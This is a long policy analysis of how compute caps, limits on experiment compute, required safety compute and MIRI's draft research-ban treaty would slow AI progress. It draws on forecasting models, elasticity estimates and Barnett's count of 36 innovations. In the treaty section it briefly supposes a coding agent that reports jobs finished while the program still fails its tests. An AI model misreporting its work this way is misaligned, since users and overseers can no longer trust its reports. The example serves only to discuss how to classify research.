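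One other improvement depended on scale. The rule developers had been using to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on favoured size too heavily. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The old rule had reduced efficiency only a little in small runs, but more in large ones.

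Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7, and everything else in the study by 2.6. Together, these made training about 3,360 times more efficient, a 2.1-fold gain each year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from transformers and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale. For someone whose training runs had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout, methods might have become only 20 times more efficient, a 1.3-fold gain each year.

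These rates make a cap look much more powerful. If *C* normally grows fivefold a year and *A* grows 2.1-fold, and freezing *C* cuts the growth of *A* to 1.3-fold, progress continues at only about 12% of its normal pace. The slowdown factor is then between 8 and 9 instead of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow the improvement of methods. They also point out that improvements whose value shows only in large runs would be hard to notice without such runs, a problem that concerns experiment compute.

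The 12% figure is probably too low for a cap introduced now. The largest models in the study had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the scale of 2023 training runs. Epoch AI doubts that it is safe to extrapolate that far. The transformer also has such a large effect on the figure because the comparison starts before it was invented. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP or above would let developers keep nearly all of the transformer's advantage, and the loss would come from future improvements of the same kind, if there are any.

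Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and did no experiments on training data. Epoch AI finds it plausible that better data explains most of the recent gains. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with AI, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Some of these methods should work under a cap.

Recent models offer some evidence that *A* can rise without much help from *C*. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 needed a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI also observes that AI improved over about a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. But OpenAI was increasing its research budget over the same period, so these models show what happens when training runs stop growing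 and experiments don't. A cap on training runs alone would create the same conditions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found a much larger effect, with progress slowing in proportion to compute, but it modelled a slowdown in a company's whole compute budget.

### Improvements that a cap leaves out

Some methods improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better when they write more steps. This uses inference compute, which a cap on training would not limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from about ten times more training compute. A company under a cap could use the chips it no longer needed for large runs to let its models reason for longer.

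Most of these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which a cap might or might not count. For models such as o1, Epoch AI estimated that this extra training used at most 30% as much compute as training the original model. If a cap counted both stages, a developer could make room for that much reinforcement learning by cutting pretraining only to 77% of the limit. If it counted only pretraining, the developer could expand reinforcement learning as far as its chips allowed. According to another estimate in Epoch AI's review, individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

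Inspectors could also have trouble recognising reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, and the chips spend much of their time producing those attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers. Monitoring under the MIRI treaty would begin by establishing whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, but reinforcement learning involves both.

Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with less training compute, which could help developers stay under a cap. DistilBERT, an early example, is a compressed version of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. At the same ratio, a copy of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model from before a ban would need 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still 15 times the MIRI limit, but if *A* tripled every year, the copy would fit after 2.5 years, compared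 with 5.7 for the original. DistilBERT is old and very small, so the saving might not carry over to current models. Even if it did, the copy would make an existing ability cheaper to sell, and would bring AGI closer only indirectly, for instance by giving a laboratory more AI assistants for the same money.

### Reinforcement learning as research and product work

A single training run could both improve a product and advance progress toward AGI. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train its model on thousands of bookkeeping tasks. Accounting firms get a more reliable product, but the model may also learn to plan a long job, notice its own mistakes and try another approach. Those skills would help it with AI research too.

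The engineers may not know which of these they are doing. They use the same method and chips for both. The difference is how far the new skills carry over to other work, which they can test only after training. Programming is the clearest case, since a computer can check code by running it, and both customers and AI researchers use the results. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks their models practise on.

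A government that classed reinforcement learning as product work would therefore exempt one of the main sources of recent progress. If it banned reinforcement learning altogether, it would also stop companies from reducing errors in models they already sell, which would delay products much more. An exemption for narrow systems such as AlphaFold wouldn't solve this, because the bookkeeping model is a general language model with extra training. Officials could instead separately limit how much reinforcement learning each model receives. Companies would then have to choose between training on commercial tasks and training on tasks that serve research, and many would look for tasks that serve both purposes.

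### When a temporary cap ends

Companies can keep buying chips while a cap on training runs is in force, which creates the compute overhang that people feared in the 2023 debate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes a model that can quantify this problem, although Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built it for a different question. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and quadrupling that share's compute doubles the speed of the research.

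Suppose the laboratory stops all capability research for the first year. Its compute quadruples in the meantime. When it resumes with the usual half of its chips, it works twice as fast as it would have at the start, finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, and ends up 5.2 months late. If it put every chip into capability research, it would be only 2.6 months late. For pauses of other lengths, Gan's equations give these delays when the laboratory returns to its usual half:

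| Length of pause | Delay that remains at the end |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 43 months |

After a pause, a laboratory can make up at most 18 months, the time the work would have taken at full speed. It can therefore recover more than half of the delay from a short pause, but most of the delay from a long one remains. A cap on training runs would probably leave less delay than the table shows, because the laboratory could keep testing ideas and would end the pause with better methods as well as more chips.

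Gan proposes that the laboratory not catch up. After a year's wait, it can follow its original schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, reach every milestone exactly a year late, and use most of the remaining chips for safety research. It would have little commercial reason to do this, so some rule would have to limit it to the smaller share after the pause.

Rivals not bound by the cap would also limit the delay. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. After that, the date of AGI would depend on developers outside the agreement.

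*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, proposes a much longer delay. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects them to do. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas it would have arrived in 2030 without action by the American and Chinese governments. Counted from publication, it takes nearly four times as long to arrive.

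In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the top human geniuses. Under the strict definition those systems are already AGI, so the plan would delay AGI by perhaps five years and superintelligence by ten. It would hardly hold back deployment. Only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to a summary of the scenario in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

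The plan restrains methods more than compute, while a cap on training runs would do the opposite. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have lasted a year could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take a day or less. A collapse in 2033 would also leave about three years of delay instead of ten.

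Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to expect an agreement not to last forever. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the treaty before it held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips could also reach an intelligence explosion, though the AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if it proved safe, but destroying chips would be very hard once people depended on them. The drawback is that new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

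Governments could also lift a cap on training runs in steps. Suppose they froze *C* for two years and then let the limit rise fivefold a year. The largest runs would stay two years behind where they would otherwise have been, but methods would not fall behind if the cap left *A* unaffected. At the growth rates used at the start, the lasting delay would then be 59% of two years, or about 14 months. If governments instead removed the limit all at once after the freeze, and companies had enough chips to return to the old trend, the delay would disappear.

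## How less computing power for experiments would act

In the estimates for a cap on training runs, methods mostly keep improving at their old pace. A limit on experiment compute would directly affect that pace. How much it would slow researchers depends on how much compute a discovery takes and how well they could manage with less.

### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, worked out how much computing power past discoveries had taken. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those from earlier versions of both models. For each one, he added up the operations for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, even those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, since some techniques take few operations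 but need many chips at once.

Experiments vary widely in how much computing power they need. The 2017 paper on the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and one machine with eight chips. A 2024 paper on training models to predict several words at a time used nearly 10,000 times as many FLOP.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine do the same calculation faster or spread it over more chips. The result is mathematically identical, so nobody has to train a whole model to check it. But five of the nine still used more hardware than eight H100 chips could provide.

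Among the other 27, operations per paper grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute limit. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would still have allowed about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100s. He concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow improvements in methods.

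His list also shows that a cap on individual training runs would have interfered little. None of the 36 papers reached the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, even when all of a paper's experiments are added together, and 24 of them stayed below 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring would begin.

### Newer methods cost more

"About half" is an average over a decade in which experiments used more and more compute. By Barnett's figures, 21 of the 36 innovations fit under the GPT-2 limit, but none of the eight from 2024 do, and seven of those eight used more than thirty times the limit. If the current trend continues, Barnett expects the median project in 2028 to use about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. He thinks limits at those levels might slow progress, though they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

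However, researchers may have used more computing power than they needed. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which had plenty of chips and good reason to test a method at large scale before building a flagship model on it. If computing power were limited, researchers would run smaller trials, stop the unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less computing power to develop.

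They could also run their chips for longer. At the speed assumed earlier for the treaty, eight H100s do about 10²³ useful operations a year. At that rate, repeating the experiments behind DeepSeekMoE, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, would take 14 months, and a project of the size Barnett forecasts for 2028 would take ten years.

The biggest gap in the data is failed experiments. Papers mostly describe what worked, and the estimates for OpenAI suggest that unreleased work takes most of a leading laboratory's research compute. If every innovation really required ten times the compute its paper reports, 15 of the 36 would fit under the GPT-2 limit instead of 21. If researchers could have managed with a tenth of the reported compute, 25 would fit. So fairly large errors in either direction would not change the count much.

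Barnett's analysis treats all 36 innovations as equally important, but they weren't. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gain in efficiency to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The transformer fits easily under the GPT-2 limit, but the Chinchilla experiments used about fifty times that limit because they were designed to find out how models behave as they grow. Many of the other papers never tested their method at large scale, and Barnett doesn't count the later work that did.

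He also leaves out closed laboratories and post-training. Closed laboratories run the largest models, so their methods may take more compute to develop. Post-training experiments may have needed less compute, at least until companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

A limit on experiments would therefore leave many discoveries possible, but Barnett's count doesn't measure how long they would take. If they came five years later, that would still be a large delay.

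### Stopping the growth in 2027 or 2029

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project tried to estimate the dates of the delay by running the group's model of AI progress with no further growth in experiment or training compute, and described the results in an online discussion. In this scenario, laboratories keep all their chips but get no more. The run uses the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", which the group defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

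| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years (a slowdown factor of 4), while stopping in 2029 delays it by only one year (a factor of about 1.8).

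The forecaster also reconstructed the 2027 result by hand. Experiment compute now grows about threefold a year and the number of researchers about twofold, and the group expects both to slow by 2030. It assumes that ten times more experiment compute produces 2.5 times more "research effort", meaning the rate at which a laboratory would find improvements if they didn't get harder to find. A hundredfold increase in staff produces perhaps three times more. On these figures, extra compute multiplies research effort by about 1.4 a year and extra staff by about 1.15. Compute then accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort:

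ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 0.7

If compute stops growing, research effort keeps growing at about 30% of its former rate. Progress on methods slows gradually, as effort falls behind the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. The slowdown isn't immediate because the laboratory has the same chips and staff just after the freeze as just before it.

A standard economic model of research shows how gradual this is. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Suppose methods had been improving steadily before the freeze. With the numbers above, their pace *t* years later, as a fraction of the old one, is

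*u*(*t*) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 e^(−0.14*t*))

Methods still improve at 76% of the old pace after one year, 63% after two, 46% after five and 34% after twelve. The average over the twelve years is 49%, which agrees with the forecaster's estimate of about half. Training compute has also stopped growing, which removes roughly half of all progress. The other half comes from better methods, which now improve at about half their old pace, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its old pace, which gives the factor of 4.

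By the same arithmetic, if training runs kept growing and only experiment compute stopped growing, progress would continue at about 75% of its old pace over those twelve years, a slowdown by a factor of 1.3. Capping training runs alone would slow progress by a factor of 2, which is within the range calculated earlier from different growth rates for methods.

Timing matters so much partly because the full effect of a freeze takes years to build up. If the freeze comes in 2027, the milestone is still about three years away even at full speed, so the slowdown has time to compound. If it comes in 2029, the milestone is little more than a year away, and methods still improve at about 85% of the old pace on average over that year. The laboratories also have two more years of chips by 2029. If experiment compute triples twice, they have nine times as much, which means 2.4 times the research effort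 under the group's assumption.

These two effects don't fully explain the full model's slowdown factor of 1.8 for 2029. In the hand calculation, frozen training runs alone would halve the pace, so the factor could not fall below 2. The full model's factor is lower, probably because AI systems do more of the coding by then and because compute would have been growing more slowly anyway.

A late freeze would delay superintelligence much more than the earlier milestone, by nearly four years, from mid-2031 to about March 2035. AGI in the strict sense should come between the two milestones, so its delay would be between one and four years.

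The default date in this run may be too late. In a forecast update, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If mid-2028 is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come a year and a half before the automated coder and might resemble the 2029 run more than the 2027 run. A freeze in 2029 would come after the automated coder.

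Other models imply an even larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that improving methods depends on investment in compute, so progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. It also assumes that AI systems could not keep improving their own software on a fixed number of chips, whereas the AI Futures model allows this up to a point.

### How much compute speeds up research

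The most important assumption in the AI Futures run is that ten times more experiment compute makes research 2.5 times faster. This means a one percent increase in compute speeds up research by about 0.4 percent, an elasticity of log₁₀ 2.5. The group based the 2.5 figure on interviews and surveys, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

Gan (2026) uses 0.5 in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same value as in his model of temporary pauses. He lists it as an assumption and does not estimate it.

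Research spending provides another way to estimate the elasticity. A company that spends well should benefit about as much from the last dollar it pays researchers as from the last dollar it spends on their chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if so, the elasticity for compute equals compute's share of research spending. Whitfill cites OpenAI's 2024 spending as $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives an elasticity of 0.59. But the $1 billion is the accounting figure Epoch AI considered incomplete. Using Epoch AI's figure of $4.5 billion for experiments and other unreleased work raises the elasticity to 0.87.

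Research in other fields depends much less on equipment than AI research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending, leaving about 30% for everything else.

| Basis | Elasticity | Pace left with half the compute | Pace left with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research in general | 0.3 | 81% | 50% |
| AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys | 0.4 | 76% | 40% |
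| Gan's assumption | 0.5 | 71% | 32% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024, reported research compute | 0.59 | 66% | 26% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI's estimate | 0.87 | 55% | 14% |

The two figures from OpenAI seem the most reliable because they start from actual spending, but they may be too high. Salaries leave out the shares that AI companies give their staff, which can be worth more than the salary. A company also cannot hire as many top researchers as it would like at the going rate, so it is doubtful that the last dollar spent on staff adds as much to progress as the last dollar spent on computing power.

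These elasticities are in tension with Barnett's count, but both can be true. At an elasticity of 0.4, a laboratory cut from 80,000 research H100s to eight would keep only 2.5% of its pace, yet Barnett finds that about half of past innovations needed no more than eight. His innovations came from many groups over a decade, whereas a large laboratory uses most of its chips to run many trials at once. With eight chips it could still test nearly any small idea, but only one after another. The elasticity also rests on people's intuitions about smaller changes, and there is no good evidence that it holds for a ten-thousandfold cut.

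### Giving compute to safety work

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a much milder restriction that would require laboratories to spend at least a fixed share of their compute on certain kinds of safety work. They could give outside safety organisations free use of their models, or do safety research themselves and publish all of it. He did not specify the share.

The proposal is meant to discourage cheating. A company that labeled ordinary capability research as safety research would have to publish the results, which its competitors could copy. Outside researchers would also be less likely to produce work that fits the company's systems. Hubinger thinks such a rule would be easy to check, because laboratories know exactly how they use their compute and many employees could report a false account.

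If the rule halved the compute for capability research, that research would slow to 76% of its former pace with the AI Futures elasticity, or 71% with Gan's. Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute to research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so halving that would free 33% of its total for the required safety work. As Hubinger describes the rule, though, the company could instead take the 33% from the compute that serves its customers. Its products would then suffer, while its capability research would continue at full speed. Hubinger also mentions a weaker version, in which any use of the models by outsiders counts toward the requirement. If that includes use by customers, Anthropic may already meet a requirement of 30%.

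The delay would be smaller than the 76% or 71% figure suggests, because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the model he used for pauses, in which the work takes 18 months at full speed. A laboratory that spends a quarter of its compute on capability research instead of the usual half needs 22.1 months, or 1.23 times as long. With an elasticity of 0.4, his equations give 21.6 months.

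In this model, compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halves the share it uses for research always has the research compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier. Its delay can approach six months but not exceed it, however long the work takes. Larsen and Dean's estimate for a much stricter rule fits this reasoning. They expect a delay of about a year if a laboratory cuts capability research from 64% of compute to 15%, which would put its research compute about 12.6 months behind.

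A fixed share thus delays the laboratory by a fixed amount of time, while a freeze on growth has a larger effect every year. To match a freeze, a government using Hubinger's rule would have to halve the share left for capability research every six months. After two years, a laboratory that had started at 50% would be down to about 3%.

### Whether people can replace chips

A laboratory that lost chips could hire more researchers or have its current ones choose experiments more carefully. Whether this would make up for the loss matters little unless the cut is large.

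Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will raise the ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is high, people and chips can easily stand in for each other. When σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, and extra people are useless without extra chips. If compute and labour start out equally important, research effort is

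*R* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, each relative to its starting level. The table shows the effort left when compute falls and the staff stays the same.

| σ | Half the compute | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.83 | 70% | 28% | 6% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Unless σ is close to zero, halving compute leaves about 70% of research effort, so Hubinger's rule would have much the same effect whoever is right about substitution. But cutting compute to a hundredth could leave a third of the original effort or almost nothing.

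The only estimates of σ for AI laboratories fall at the two ends of the table. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The size of this response gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

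Whitfill and Wu then counted only the experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, since a convincing test of a new method may have to grow as models do. Each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This approach gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

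Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at these companies, so both results assume it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates of σ depend on whether that fraction changed over time, not on its exact value. The assumption affects the second estimate most, because if the fraction is constant, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the data can't be used to measure how companies respond when it does. The estimate then depends only on how the number of employees moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for this reason.

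The first estimate isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of compute. Below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of chips would increasingly hold back even a large research staff.

Barnett's trend slightly favours the first assumption. The computing power used for experiments in the papers he studied grew 2.53-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. The published experiments therefore became smaller relative to the largest models, yet they still produced methods that Meta and DeepSeek wanted to use. The evidence is weak because these papers rarely include the large tests that companies run before adopting a method.

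If researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models, a cap on the size of training runs would keep those experiments from needing more and more computing power. A company whose supply of chips kept growing could then run more experiments every year, and methods might even improve faster than before. Limiting the computing power used for experiments as well would prevent this speedup.

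Most forecasts assume a value for σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. With that value, even unlimited research labour could speed up progress only about thirtyfold if compute stayed fixed. In the AI Futures model, the limit is fifteenfold for coding labour. These limits matter most when AI systems supply the labour, because no laboratory could hire enough people to come near them. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of this parameter, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question to future research.

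Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the two estimates inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose a survey asking managers how much more progress they could make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would still be judgements, but they would come from people who decide every week which experiments get chips.

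## How a ban on research or publication would act

Better methods weaken every limit on computing power, because they let a developer do more with the chips the limit allows. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must watch also shrinks by two-thirds each year, until they must watch home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think doing so would be wrong in any case.

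A single discovery could also suddenly weaken a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Their treaty would leave 16 H100s unmonitored, and those chips would need about five years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. After another jump of that size, they could train an equally capable model in about eight months. Methods outside deep learning might need so little compute that a cap would never affect them. Scher and colleagues think much better methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

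The growth rates used earlier for training caps, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold a year for the efficiency of methods, give a rough idea of what a research ban would add. The table shows the slowdown factor for a range of assumptions about how much the ban slows research.

| Pace of methods under the ban | Training compute keeps growing | Training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
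| Unchanged | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| A tenth | 1.6 | 25 |

If AGI would take three years without a ban, even a very effective ban on its own would extend that to less than five, because companies could keep enlarging their training runs. If governments also froze training compute, AGI would take more than seventy years. These figures assume that the ban covers everyone, lasts the whole time, and leaves no route to AGI that needs little compute.

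### The research clauses in MIRI's draft treaty

Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes new ways of training general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It also includes methods for training a model across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor, the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and research outside machine learning that seems likely to lead to superintelligence. Examples of this last category in the commentary include brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

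MIRI has also drafted a broader version for the companion website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article VIII of the draft covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications.

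Under both versions, an international body would class restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the body review it. In every member country, it would be illegal to do banned work, fund it, teach it, publish it or provide chips for it. Neither draft specifies which research belongs in which class, and the body could reclassify research later. The size of the delay depends heavily on these decisions. If the body classed most work on training methods as controlled, laboratories could continue that work while being monitored, and the methods might improve almost as fast as before.

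### Four projects under the treaty

| Project | Scher and colleagues' draft | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient optimiser | Restricted if the saving is dramatic | Restricted |
| A medical imaging model | Exempt | Probably legal |
| A reliability fix for a coding agent | Depends on how engineers make the fix | Depends on how engineers make the fix |
| A theory of cortical learning | Restricted if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence | Restricted once it becomes a design for AI |

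A new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, might save 10% of the compute. That is a small gain, but eleven such savings in a row would cut the total by more than two thirds, about a year's progress at the usual rate. Officials could also underrate an important method. The Chinchilla rule, for example, saved little compute in small runs, so it would have looked minor in a small test.

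The website version avoids this problem by restricting every gain in efficiency, so it would also restrict a lot of product work. Some of the research behind a cheaper model such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would need permission or be illegal.

Either version would have little effect on a team that trains a model to read X-rays with known methods. But hospitals have few scans of rare diseases, so the team may look for a way to train the model on fewer examples. If it finds one, developers could probably use it in general-purpose models too, which is the kind of advance Scher and colleagues want to prevent. They anticipate such accidental discoveries, and their draft would have each country set up a secure system for reporting and containing them.

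The coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests programs on its own, is harder to classify. Suppose it often reports that a job is finished when the program still fails its tests. Engineers could add ordinary software that stops the agent from finishing until the tests pass. This changes no training method, so the text of Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't clearly apply, although they write in their commentary that they also want to cover improvements in how models run. The engineers could instead use reinforcement learning to teach the model to check its work. As in the earlier bookkeeping example, that skill might carry over to other work, which could make the fix restricted research. Customers and AI researchers who use the agent would see much the same improvement either way.

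A neuroscientist's theory of how the cortex learns might contain no computer code. The website version restricts "computer" paradigms, so it would presumably apply only once someone turned the theory into a program. Under the other draft, officials would have to judge whether the theory could lead to superintelligence before anyone had built anything impressive with it. If they wrongly judged it harmless, the important idea would already be public. They could restrict all such neuroscience to be safe, but that would conflict with Scher and colleagues' hope of doing almost no harm to research outside AI.

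The line between core and applied work is therefore clear for narrow products built with known methods, but not for new methods, because whether a new method is legal depends on its effects, which nobody knows until someone has done the research. A list of approved methods would be much clearer. Scher and colleagues already suggest one for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a list would hold back new products as well as AGI if it covered all general-purpose AI, though people could keep using existing models.

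### Whether researchers would comply

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started from the 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. A much smaller group may be essential. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, keep track of who employs them, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research.

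The interviews at least seem feasible. If one official can do 200 a year, 25 officials could interview all 5,000 people annually, and 350 could interview the roughly 70,000 who attend top AI conferences. But researchers can lie, so the draft also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. The small estimates count only the people who do this work now, and nobody knows how many of the 70,000 could replace them.

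*Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. That percentage is a guess, and even if it is right, five of the 5,000 and 70 of the 70,000 would not be deterred. The outcome would then depend on what those few people could do without legal pay, colleagues or computers.

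Most researchers would stop if they could no longer legally be paid for the work. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that governments could also pay them to work on something else. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The few who refused could still continue the banned research if a rich backer or a government paid them.

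A ban would leave researchers with fewer colleagues, which would hurt large projects most. OpenAI listed 470 contributors to GPT-5, and a secret group would struggle to recruit that many, though a new idea may need only one or two people.

Cutting off access to computers is the weakest step. Anyone could still own 16 H100s, and Barnett's count of 36 innovations suggests that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of them. An illegal group could therefore find and test many ideas, but it couldn't check them in a large training run without risking discovery. That would seriously hinder work on language models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the biggest gains depended on scale, but it would matter little for a method that needs few chips.

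Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI undetected. A research ban is thus easiest to enforce against work that needs many chips, and limits on compute already hold that work back.

Companies could also evade the definitions. A company could describe a general model as a tool for drug discovery while training it on thousands of other tasks. Auditors inside the company would have a good chance of noticing this. They would find it harder to object if the company said, perhaps honestly, that drug discovery needs a model that can plan and reason about almost anything.

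### Secret state programmes

A government that breaks a treaty restricting AI research can itself give researchers pay, colleagues and computers. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly optimistic about bans within one country. He argues that governments already forbid some biological and chemical research, and that serious enforcement usually deters people even when it can't catch everyone. He is much less optimistic about one country checking on another. The United States might confirm that China is building no new data centres, but ruling out a secret research team using chips that inspectors had missed would be much harder.

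Carlsmith calculates that such a team could catch up with a leader that has stopped in a little over two years if it has 10% of the leader's compute, and in about four and a half years if it has 1%. This assumes that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. He expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people and chips would be devoted to them. If they improved at half the speed, catching up would take twice as long, though AI systems that do research could shorten that time.

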